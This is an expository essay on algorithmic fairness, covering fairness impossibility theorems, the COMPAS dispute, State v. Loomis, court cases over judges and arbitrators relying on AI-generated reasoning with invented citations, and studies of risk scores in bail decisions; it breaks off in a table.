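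Suppose a bank lends to two groups of 1,000 people each, and half of each group are careful with money. In the second group, 10% of careful people and 50% of careless people default. In the first group, discrimination by employers raises these rates to 30% and 70%. The bank flags everyone who is careless. This is counterfactually fair, because being in the other group would not have changed how careful anyone was.

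| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| PPV | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 17% |

The bank ignores the effect of discrimination on who defaults, so its flags indicate different risks of default for the two groups. To make them indicate the same risk, it would have to take that effect into account, which would penalize the victims of discrimination. Whether this conflict arises depends on the causal relationships involved. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) note that nobody can observe counterfactuals directly, and they use the causal context to connect counterfactuals to group measures that auditors can observe.

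### Degrees of unfairness

The theorems treat each criterion as something a score either meets or fails, but a court may care more about how badly it fails. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for this. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For outcomes with only two values, they prove that

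miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (a − b)

Miscalibration measures how much the chance of being a positive differs between groups among people with the same score. Imbalance measures how much the average score differs between groups among people with the same outcome. Both measures give more weight where there are many people from each group. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 for positives and 0 for everyone else. The variable a is the share of positives who belong to group A, and b is the share of non-positives who do.

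Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. In the worked example, a is 71% and b is 38%. Suppose the court gives everyone flagged a score of 0.7 and everyone else a score of 0.16. The second score is the rate of reoffending among unflagged people across both groups. The court could instead calibrate the scores within each group.

| | Same scores for both groups | Calibrated within groups |
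|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| Unfairness budget | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Share due to miscalibration | 65% | 0% |
| Share due to imbalance among people who will not reoffend | 35% | 90% |
| Share due to imbalance among reoffenders | 0% | 10% |

Calibration removes one kind of unfairness but increases the other. The total falls only slightly, because the calibrated scores are only a little more accurate. If a and b stay the same, more accurate predictions always reduce total unfairness. Accuracy may trade off against one particular criterion, but the common idea that fairness requires giving up accuracy is misleading here.

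But the budget is a poor target for a regulator. Imbalance against a group among positives can cancel imbalance in its favour among everyone else, so a total of zero doesn't guarantee that anyone is treated fairly. The weights also reflect numbers of people, not how much they suffer. The result doesn't necessarily hold for outcomes with many values, such as the size of a debt. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect prediction of such an outcome is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' averages differ.

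### Why no checklist is complete

Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair. Unlike the earlier theorems, theirs holds even when base rates are equal. It applies when the groups' data differ in some way and each criterion compares the average of some quantity in one group with its average in the other.

The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion tests one direction, and the algorithm passes if the vector has no component in that direction. However many directions an auditor tests, the vector still has a component in some direction, and the algorithm will fail a criterion that tests that direction.

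The theorem counts any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including one nobody has reason to care about, such as a liking for red cars, so it does not show that every algorithm wrongs someone. An auditor with a good account of which differences matter needs to check only those. The theorem does refute the claim that passing a standard set of tests guarantees that an algorithm is fair. Smola and Smola also show that a well-chosen list of tests limits how large the remaining differences can be, so longer checklists can still be useful.

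Unequal results can arise even if everyone agrees on one criterion. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, identifies three sources: some groups' outcomes are harder to predict, small groups provide less data to learn from, and a model may be too simple to capture the patterns in one group. If the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of one group, for example, equal accuracy means being wrong about at least 20% of every group. The result on limited data describes the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee of equal accuracy but does not show how large the gap will be in a particular court.

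### Ways round the theorems

Each of the following proposals relaxes one of the theorems' assumptions.

The simplest way around the conflict is to accept small violations of the criteria. According to Elzayn and Goldin, Bell and colleagues found in 2023 that this can make it feasible to meet several criteria approximately, especially with accurate models. It works well when base rates are close. If group A's base rate were 22% instead of 50%, the same PPV and false negative rate would give it a false positive rate of 8.5%, against 7.5% in group B, a difference few people would object to. With the actual base rates, a court could hardly call the difference small.

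Another option is to calibrate the scores but equalise the errors in the decisions based on them. Raghavan credits this idea to Reich and Vijaykumar. In the worked example, suppose the court replaces group B's scores with two new ones, so that 380 people have a score of 0.37 and 620 have a score of 0.10:

| | Score if detained | Score if released | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
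| Group A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| Group B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 30% | 30% |

The court detains everyone with a score above one third. Its scores are calibrated within both groups, it uses the same threshold for everybody, and the error rates are equal across the groups. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because people who would not reoffend still have a higher average score in group A than in the other group. The positive predictive value, which is the share of detained people who would reoffend, also differs between the groups.

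To produce group B's new scores from the original flags, the developer has to discard information by randomly mixing people with a 70% risk and people with a 7.5% risk. The court then sees 37% for a defendant whose risk the developer could have stated much more precisely. This method is hard to defend to the 180 extra people it wrongly detains. It also assumes that the judge simply applies the threshold, and Raghavan doubts that this would always be acceptable. A judge who looked at the scores and used her own discretion would upset the balance.

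A system could also leave some cases to a human. If the cases it kept had the same base rate in both groups, it could meet every criterion on them. But the theorem would still apply to the whole process, including the human's decisions, so this mostly shifts the conflict to the cases the human decides.

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), Beigang proposes that auditors test for fairness by comparing black and white defendants matched on other characteristics, such as age and criminal record, rather than all black defendants with all white defendants. Groups matched on everything that affects reoffending have the same base rate, so equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict.

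In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) matched black and white defendants in the COMPAS data by sex, age, number of earlier convictions and charge.

| | All defendants | Matched defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 8,732 | 2,000 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 22 points | 8 points |
| Gap in true and false positive rates, added together | 0.42 | 0.14 |
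| Gap in PPV | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Difference between the last two | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Matching brought the two criteria much closer together, but COMPAS still wrongly flagged black defendants more often. The matched sample was also unusual, since about half the defendants in it had no earlier convictions, compared with 29% of all defendants, and some records appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce biases of its own. Matching also treats the criminal record as a legitimate basis for comparison, which is doubtful if heavier policing gave black defendants longer records. It changes only the audit, so it does not lead to anyone's release from jail.

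The last proposal is to change the base rates, which the theorems treat as fixed. People may behave differently if they know how a system will judge them. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty model a two-stage design. The institution first equalises the error rates, randomising decisions where necessary. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups comply with the rule equally often. When the base rates and error rates are both equal, so are the PPVs.

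The drawback is that the same decision may now have different consequences, such as a larger fine for a flagged person in one group than in the other. Penn and Patty compare this to income-based fines and say they aren't recommending it. But an income-based fine is meant to hurt rich and poor equally, whereas a fine based on race would plainly be disparate treatment. Penn and Patty also find many cases where equal penalties are compatible with the other criteria. Their model assumes that people respond to incentives, which is more plausible for tax compliance than for crimes committed on impulse.

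### What adjusting a system costs

Many of these proposals rely on post-processing, which changes a system's decisions without retraining it. It can be expensive, as it was for the lender in Hardt and colleagues' estimates. Raghavan reports a more general result by Pleiss and colleagues that, even when two criteria are compatible, a developer may have to make predictions worse for one group without improving them for any other. The court in the worked example did this when it drew lots among the people it had flagged in group A.

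Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, measured the effects of one widely available tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a different threshold for each group. He ran eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education, with two or three models in each. The effect depended on how unequal the decisions were beforehand:

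| Gap in favourable decisions before adjustment | Cases | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | Narrowed the gap in 9 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | Widened the gap in 3 |

Each of the five failures in the first row became a success when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds using separate data, which suggests that the tool had partly been fitting chance patterns. The near-fair cases are too few to support a general rule, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Even so, an organisation whose system is already close to parity should check whether an adjustment will help before making it.

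Narla also found that identical runs of the tool produced different results because it decides some cases at random. He made the experiments repeatable by setting the starting point of the random number generator, but a borderline applicant's result still depends on a number that has nothing to do with her.

### The argument that fairness is impossible

People often summarise the theorems by saying that fairness is impossible. That conclusion needs moral premises as well as mathematical ones:

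1. A fair score must be calibrated within groups.
2. A fair score must also have equal error rates.
3. The groups' base rates differ.
4. The score does not predict perfectly.
5. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated and have equal error rates.
6. So no score is fair.

The theorem proves the fifth premise, and the conclusion follows from the five premises together. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the other four premises.

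Northpointe, most specialists in risk assessment, Long, and Hedden (in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*) reject the second premise, so they don't take the theorem to show that a score can't be fair. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts the first premise, at least where the lack of calibration results from different base rates. Hellman rejects both, because she thinks calibration concerns beliefs rather than actions and treats unequal errors only as a sign of possible unfairness. The theorem shows only that the requirements in the first two premises can't both be met, so it doesn't favour any of these positions.

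The third premise is a factual claim, and skewed arrest records may exaggerate the difference in base rates. Raghavan describes work by Blum and Stangl showing that, under some assumptions about biased data, requiring equal error rates makes decisions more accurate. But if the true base rates differ at all, an imperfect score can't meet both criteria exactly.

Nobody seriously disputes the fourth premise for crime or job performance. But both the third and fourth premises could become less true over time, so the word "impossible" needs care. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) call these premises background conditions in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*. They discuss *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, in which Otto Sahlgren uses philosophical work on feasibility to reach a cautiously optimistic view. A court that cannot meet both criteria this year may come closer in twenty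 years if society changes, but that is little help to someone awaiting trial now.

One can also accept all the premises and conclude that some unfairness will remain whatever the court does. Fairness can require both criteria even though the court cannot meet both, because what the court should do is a separate question from who has grounds for complaint. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once can keep only one promise, but still owes the other person an apology. Similarly, a court might be right to use calibrated scores and still owe something to harmless people in group A, who bear more of its mistakes. This view fits the strength of the complaints on both sides better than the claim that one side has none. However, it assumes that both criteria are genuine requirements, which the theorem cannot show.

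### Green's critique

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that the dilemma seems so severe because most people in this debate judge a single decision in isolation. They ignore why the groups already differed and what happens to people afterward.

Green's best example is a perfect risk score. It would be calibrated and make no errors, so it would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. In the worked example, the court would detain all 500 reoffenders in group A and all 200 in group B. If group A's higher rate of reoffending is due to past and present oppression, Green says, the court would be punishing its members for conditions others forced on them, even though the score meets both criteria.

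He criticises two common responses to the theorems. One is to choose calibration and treat the decision as a fair contest in which only a defendant's risk matters. This accepts differences in risk as if they were natural. The other is to use mathematics to balance the criteria. He thinks this makes the trade-offs clearer but assumes the only options are to detain or release people.

Green proposes two kinds of reform instead. The first would reduce the differences in risk through measures such as better access to education, welfare and housing, or decriminalising some conduct. The second would make it less harmful to be judged high risk. For example, courts could detain fewer people and offer support to those likely to reoffend. He reports that several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no observed rise in reoffending. He also cites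 evidence that detention prevents some crimes in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, leaving no net effect on crime.

The perfect score is a strong argument against treating the statistical criteria as sufficient for justice. It is less clear that Green has escaped the impossibility, since he accepts that the criteria remain mathematically incompatible when decision-makers judge individuals in an unequal society. Even a programme that gives help instead of punishment has to predict who needs it, and Raghavan points out that those predictions will also be miscalibrated or have unequal errors. The resulting harm is smaller, however. Most of the reforms are also beyond the power of a judge deciding bail, who can't build houses or rewrite the drug laws.

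A judge can sometimes choose a less harmful restriction than jail, and legislators can give her more such options. Someone who thinks both fairness criteria are binding has a particular reason to support these alternatives. The court can't compensate the harmless people it detains, because it doesn't know who they are, but if it orders electronic monitoring instead, they will all lose less.

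## Being judged as an individual, with reasons and a hearing

Suppose two groups reoffended equally often, and a court's risk scores treated them identically by every statistical measure. A defendant jailed on one of those scores could still object that the court had judged him by other people's conduct, given him no explanation, or let a machine decide. None of these objections depends on comparing his group with another, so they are matters of non-comparative justice.

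### Judged by what others did

A score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten people with records like the defendant's later reoffended. Many people think it unfair to jail him because of the actions of people he has probably never met.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement generalises. A judge who releases a man because he has a job and a family relies on how men with jobs and families usually behave. Even an eyewitness is useful only because people with a clear view are usually right about what they saw. Schauer's reply defeats the objection in its general form, so anyone who still presses it has to explain which generalisations are unfair.

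One suggestion is for decision-makers to use more detailed information to compare each person with a smaller, more similar group. This usually improves accuracy, but the court is still judging the defendant by what others did and still has to choose the group.

Benjamin Eidelson thinks that judging people as individuals means respecting their own choices. On his account, a decision-maker may use statistics, even about race or sex, but must also give reasonable weight to available evidence of how the person has used their freedom to shape their life. Nor may the decision-maker treat the person as incapable of choosing differently from others like them. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether a defendant's parent was ever jailed, which the defendant did not choose. A judge who relied on that answer and ignored a drug treatment programme the defendant had completed would fail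 Eidelson's test, even if the prediction were fairly accurate.

In 2011, Lippert-Rasmussen doubted that a right to be treated as an individual could explain much of what is wrong with profiling. If the right requires a decision-maker to use all the relevant information, that includes statistics about a person's group, so someone can profile people and still treat them as individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he and Schauer also think equality sometimes requires us to ignore individual differences. These are good reasons to doubt a general right, but they are a weaker answer to a defendant whose judge ignored the treatment programme, because he is asking the court to consider evidence it already had.

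### The gatecrasher puzzle

Courts resist purely statistical evidence even when it is very strong. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous in 1977 with a case about gatecrashers. In one version, 1,000 people watch a match in a stadium, but only 10 paid. The organisers issued no tickets. They pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission, with only the head count as evidence.

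A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and this one is 99% likely to be true. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. If they could win this case, they could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, despite knowing that 10 of them had paid. A court would accept the word of a witness who saw the man climb the fence, even if such witnesses are right only 95% of the time, so the problem can't be that the evidence is too unreliable.

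David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the difference between the witness and the head count is sensitivity. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence, but the head count would have been almost the same. They linked this to incentives, since someone who will lose in court whether or not he pays has no legal reason to pay. Schauer is less impressed by the distinction, because a court that prefers a less reliable witness to a more reliable statistic will make more mistakes.

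The gatecrasher puzzle applies directly to a benefits office that accuses a claimant of fraud because most people with similar files committed it. It applies less directly to bail, because a court predicting a future crime can't have witnesses to it and has to generalise. The point about incentives still matters, though, since a defendant's behaviour can affect a risk score based on his own convictions but not one based on his parent's imprisonment. The puzzle therefore gives courts a reason to avoid certain inputs, but not to reject risk scores altogether.

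### Showing that one is an exception

The 10 spectators who paid have no tickets to prove it. The philosopher David Gray Grant argues that disadvantaged people are often in a similar position. They tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find it hard to show that they differ from their neighbours. He calls this evidentiary unfairness.

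A bank can wrongly reject more poor applicants than rich ones even when both groups are equally likely to repay. Suppose 1,000 rich people and 1,000 poor people apply for loans, and 800 in each group would repay. The bank can recognise some of these 800 by their long credit histories, which no one who would default has. Among the rich, 600 have such a history, but only 200 of the poor do, because few lenders ever gave them credit. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. Applicants without a long history fall below that threshold, at 50% for the rich and 75% for the poor, so the bank rejects 200 rich applicants and 600 poor applicants who would have repaid.

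| | Rich applicants | Poor applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and have a long credit history | 600 | 200 |
| Would repay, but have no such history | 200 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of repaying without the history | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those who would repay whom the bank rejects | 25% | 75% |

The bank estimates everyone's chances correctly from the evidence it has, but it is still three times as likely to turn away a poor applicant who would repay as a rich one who would. Grant's point helps explain why unequal error rates can seem unfair even when nobody has been careless. It also suggests that the bank could remedy this by accepting other evidence, such as a record of paying rent on time.

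### When an arbitrary error shuts someone out everywhere

Some applicants are rejected for no good reason. In an earlier example, a bank's program learned to reject people called Jamila because a few past borrowers with that name had defaulted. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, as long as the name isn't standing in for race or another protected trait. Jamila can go to another bank. It becomes a problem when every bank uses the same program, because then she can't borrow from any of them.

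Suppose 1,000 people, all of whom would repay a loan, each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. The table compares lenders whose errors are independent with lenders that share one system.

| | Independent errors | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People no lender rejects | About 349 | 900 |
| People every lender rejects | Almost certainly 0 | 100 |

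The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, so an auditor who checked each lender separately would see no difference. But when they share a system, the mistakes all fall on the same 100 people. Buying from different suppliers may not prevent this, because programs trained on the same data can learn the same false pattern. Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday is similar. He says one company's software screened his applications for more than 100 jobs, though he has not proved that it made any mistakes about him.

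Creel and Hellman's view fits lenders and employers better than it fits courts. No particular bank owes Jamila a loan, and if one rejects her she can apply to another. But a court owes a harmless defendant his freedom, and he can't apply to another court for bail, so a single arbitrary error can wrong him.

### The claim to reasons

If the bank had to tell Jamila that her name counted against her, she could challenge the decision immediately. Some explanations of automated decisions would help her more than others. An audit might show that the program is right 95% of the time without revealing why it rejected her. A list of the factors that weighed most heavily in her case would expose the mistake. The bank could also tell her what would have changed the result, such as a higher income, but this explanation might be true and still leave out her name.

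According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know beforehand how officials will make a decision so that they can plan, and afterwards how officials made it so that they can correct errors. A claimant who knows that a missed appointment will stop her benefit can make sure she attends. If the office stops it anyway and tells her why, she can prove that she attended. Renée Jorgensen, also a philosopher, thinks such knowledge matters especially in criminal law, which has to be public to be legitimate.

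Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe people appropriate consideration, and that showing someone this respect may require giving them access to the factors behind a decision. On this view, explanations could also matter when a system never makes mistakes, whereas they would be unnecessary if their only value was in catching errors. For example, a prisoner refused parole could reasonably want to know why, even if he was sure that the board was right. Vredenburgh's view also supports giving him an explanation, because he may want to know what to do before his next hearing.

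Both views count against using a system so complex that nobody can say which facts mattered. Neither requires a court to publish its software's code, which few defendants could read.

### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered these complaints in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison.

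Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check that the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed his answers. The score described groups, so he argued that his sentence was not an individual one. The score also took account of his sex.

The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It found the sentence individual enough because the score was only one of several factors and the judge was free to disagree with it. It also found that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

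The court also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must include a warning that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, that some studies have raised questions about race, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

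The ruling is weakest on secrecy. Loomis could find out whether the software had the wrong number of arrests, but not whether it gave arrests too much weight, which is the kind of error that lost Jamila her loan. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked. The limits are also hard to enforce, since a judge who has seen a high score may be influenced by it and sincerely give other reasons. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts.

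### Whether only a human may judge

Loomis at least had a human judge who could disagree with the software. That might matter because, according to the philosopher Linda Eggert, machines have no moral duties and lack what she calls moral receptiveness, the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A program can calculate that a prison sentence will separate a mother from her children, but on Eggert's view it can't appreciate why that matters.

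Critics reply that human judges are often worse than this suggests. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a risk score's recommendation against cash bail when the defendant was black. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that people and machines both learn by generalising from experience, which leaves both open to bias. The law professor Michael Selmi calls the human mind the ultimate black box. Judges give reasons, but nobody can verify that those reasons produced the decision. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether to demand better explanations from machines than from people.

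These replies are strong against the view that human judges are better because they are more accurate. Eggert's argument is different, because it would apply even to a machine that was always right. It is stronger for some decisions than others. Someone whose income is £500 below a benefit limit loses little if a program approves the claim without appreciating anything. A defendant who asks for mercy wants someone to be moved by his circumstances, and a correct calculation is a poor substitute for that.

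Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, instead bases the case for human judges on reasons. In his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court has authority over the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for their particular case and can defend it. He says statistical systems can't supply that justification because they produce correlations. That is true of COMPAS, but a language model can produce pages of reasons about a particular case. De Oliveira's better point is that someone has to be able to defend the reasons. A judge who signs reasons she hasn't thought about can't defend them, a problem several courts had to deal with in 2026.

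### Judges and arbitrators who let AI decide

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million for places it said it had kept available, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because notice of the dispute came too late. He cited an article, three court judgments and an earlier award, none of which existed.

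Quebec law does not allow a court to annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong or used AI. Sheehan relied instead on the rule that an arbitration must follow the procedure the parties agreed on. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to have him decide. Sheehan also held that an arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, and that writing reasons is part of deciding well, because people who try to justify a first impression often find it is wrong. An arbitrator may use clerks and researchers but must remain responsible for the reasons.

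The award may have reached the right result. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, and he rejected the claimants' argument that the time limit was contrary to public policy. The duty to decide in person therefore protects something besides accuracy. But Sheehan also considered the effect on the outcome, finding that the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had checked his sources. He added that minor uses of AI might not justify annulment, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a correct decision despite such a fault.

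Sheehan inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. That inference is persuasive for the arbitrator's reasons, since no real source supported them. It is less certain for the result, because the arbitrator could have reached his own decision and then asked a program for citations.

Parties to an arbitration can also agree to give AI a larger role, as they do with the American Arbitration Association's system. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls a South African appeal about an award he had drafted as an arbitrator's assistant. The court upheld the award because the parties had agreed to his help, and it said the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgement. That test also applies to software, but people who go to court usually don't choose their judge or agree to her methods.

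The High Court of South Africa faced the issue in *FJL v TGO* (2026). An acting judge had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. The father's lawyers found false citations and misattributed quotations in the judgment, including a citation of a case that did not exist. Two of the three judges on appeal upheld the order as correct and declined to discuss AI.

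The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. She reconsidered the order using real law, reached the same result and referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Her remarks about machines don't bind later courts, because her decision didn't depend on them.

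Opperman contrasted her approach with that of India's Supreme Court, which had held earlier that month that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents had no bearing on the result. The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But it can make a party who did nothing wrong argue a sound case again. In *FJL v TGO*, it would have left two children waiting longer to learn where they would go to school.

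T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge, alleging that she had let AI decide his motions without any human thought. She had rejected five of them for lacking a required heading. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and that a person who had looked would have seen it. A federal court dismissed his suit in August 2026. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", so Parlade was immune even if the allegation was true (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*).

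The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that nothing in its ruling supports the claim that she had. It also did not approve of judges handing their decisions to software. Judicial immunity covers even malicious rulings, so it does not imply approval. The usual remedy for such rulings is an appeal, which has also worked in some cases involving false citations. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce ruling that relied on invented cases, and that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew error-filled rulings after litigants complained.

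All these litigants had visible errors to point to. A judge who corrected a program's citations before adopting its reasoning would have delegated just as much but left no such errors. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* explains that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that they honour their oath, so a litigant could hardly ever prove that a machine had decided the case. Official guidance in England and New Zealand does not generally require judges to disclose their use of AI. Non-binding Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted with. A draft South African policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document and name the tool they used.

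## Risk scores in use in courts and welfare offices

Most officials who use risk scores still make the decision themselves, so a fair score doesn't guarantee fair decisions. A judge could have a perfectly calibrated score and follow it only when the defendant is white. The COMPAS dispute was almost entirely about the fairness of the score. Unfair decisions made with a score can still be fairer than the ones officials made without it. An evaluation therefore has to assess separately how fair the score is, how fair the resulting decisions are, and whether either improves on what came before.

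### Measuring bias in human judges

Showing that a risk score improves judges' decisions requires measuring how judges decide without one. Release rates alone aren't enough, because a gap between black and white defendants might reflect differences in how likely they are to miss court or commit a crime. Records of misconduct don't solve this problem, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

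Released defendants are a biased sample because judges try to release the safest people. In the worked example, released defendants reoffend at rates of 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B, below the base rates of 50% and 20%. A researcher who looked only at released defendants would underestimate the risk in both groups, and would think group A was four times as likely to reoffend as group B when it is two and a half times as likely.

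Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way around this problem. New York City assigns bail judges almost at random to people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges get similar defendants, but some release far more than others. If one judge released everybody, her records would show the true rate of misconduct. No judge is that lenient, so they extended the trend among the most lenient judges. Suppose that 24% of released black defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 80% of them, and 27% under judges who release 90%. Extending the line gives 30% for a judge who releases them all.

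With those rates they could estimate how differently a judge treats black and white defendants who would behave in the same way:

Δ = (1 − m)Δ₀ + mΔ₁

Here Δ₀ is the white release rate minus the black release rate among defendants who would not commit misconduct, Δ₁ is the same gap among defendants who would, and m is the share of all defendants who would.

The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black ones. By the most conservative estimate, the gap was still 4.2 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of the judges favoured white defendants. The gap was wider among stricter judges and among those who saw fewer black defendants.

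This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but Δ combines the gaps in the two error rates, so it has the same difficulties as equalized odds. In the worked example, Δ₀ is 22.5 points and Δ₁ is zero. With m at 35%, Δ is 14.6 points, about half of the 30-point gap in release rates, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Long would deny that a gap of this kind is unfair in itself. Arnold and colleagues include it on purpose because they want to measure disparate impact from any cause. They also fitted a more detailed model of how judges decide, which needs stronger assumptions, and found that some of the gap came from racial bias, with judges holding black defendants to a stricter standard. Long would object to that too. Neither estimate covers bias in whom the police arrest.

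The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News.

### Replacing judges in a simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether a computer could predict defendants' behavior better than judges. They trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. One comparison started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the researchers didn't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The model "jailed" the riskiest of the released defendants until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The researchers then compared misconduct among the remaining defendants with misconduct among those the stricter judges had released.

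*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* estimates that using a predictive model in bail decisions could cut misconduct by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without more misconduct. The model could do either while reducing racial disparities. The paper's 2017 version reports similar results in national data and suggests that judges err by treating noise as signal.

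These estimates are an upper limit on what a score might achieve in court, because decisions in the simulation always followed the model's predictions. They also count a judge as mistaken whenever she jails a safer person and releases a riskier one, though she may have had a reason unrelated to risk, such as a defendant's sick child.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges have had some form of risk assessment since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the 12 questions in the version introduced in March 2011, with the points for each. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw only the category.

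In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants accounted for 90% of cases, but just before the law, judges let only 32% of them avoid money bail.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Since the method of scoring hadn't changed, Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because the legislature would now share it.

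The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had been ignoring. The 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* estimates that judges were already using the category in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20% or so, it estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants close to the cutoff.

Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes most of the difference to judges who saw more black defendants responding less to the advice. This can create a disparity even if every judge is impartial. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 moderate-risk cases and at first spare 30% of defendants of each race from money bail. After the law, the first judge raises her rate to 50% and the second stays at 30%.

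| | First judge | Second judge | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
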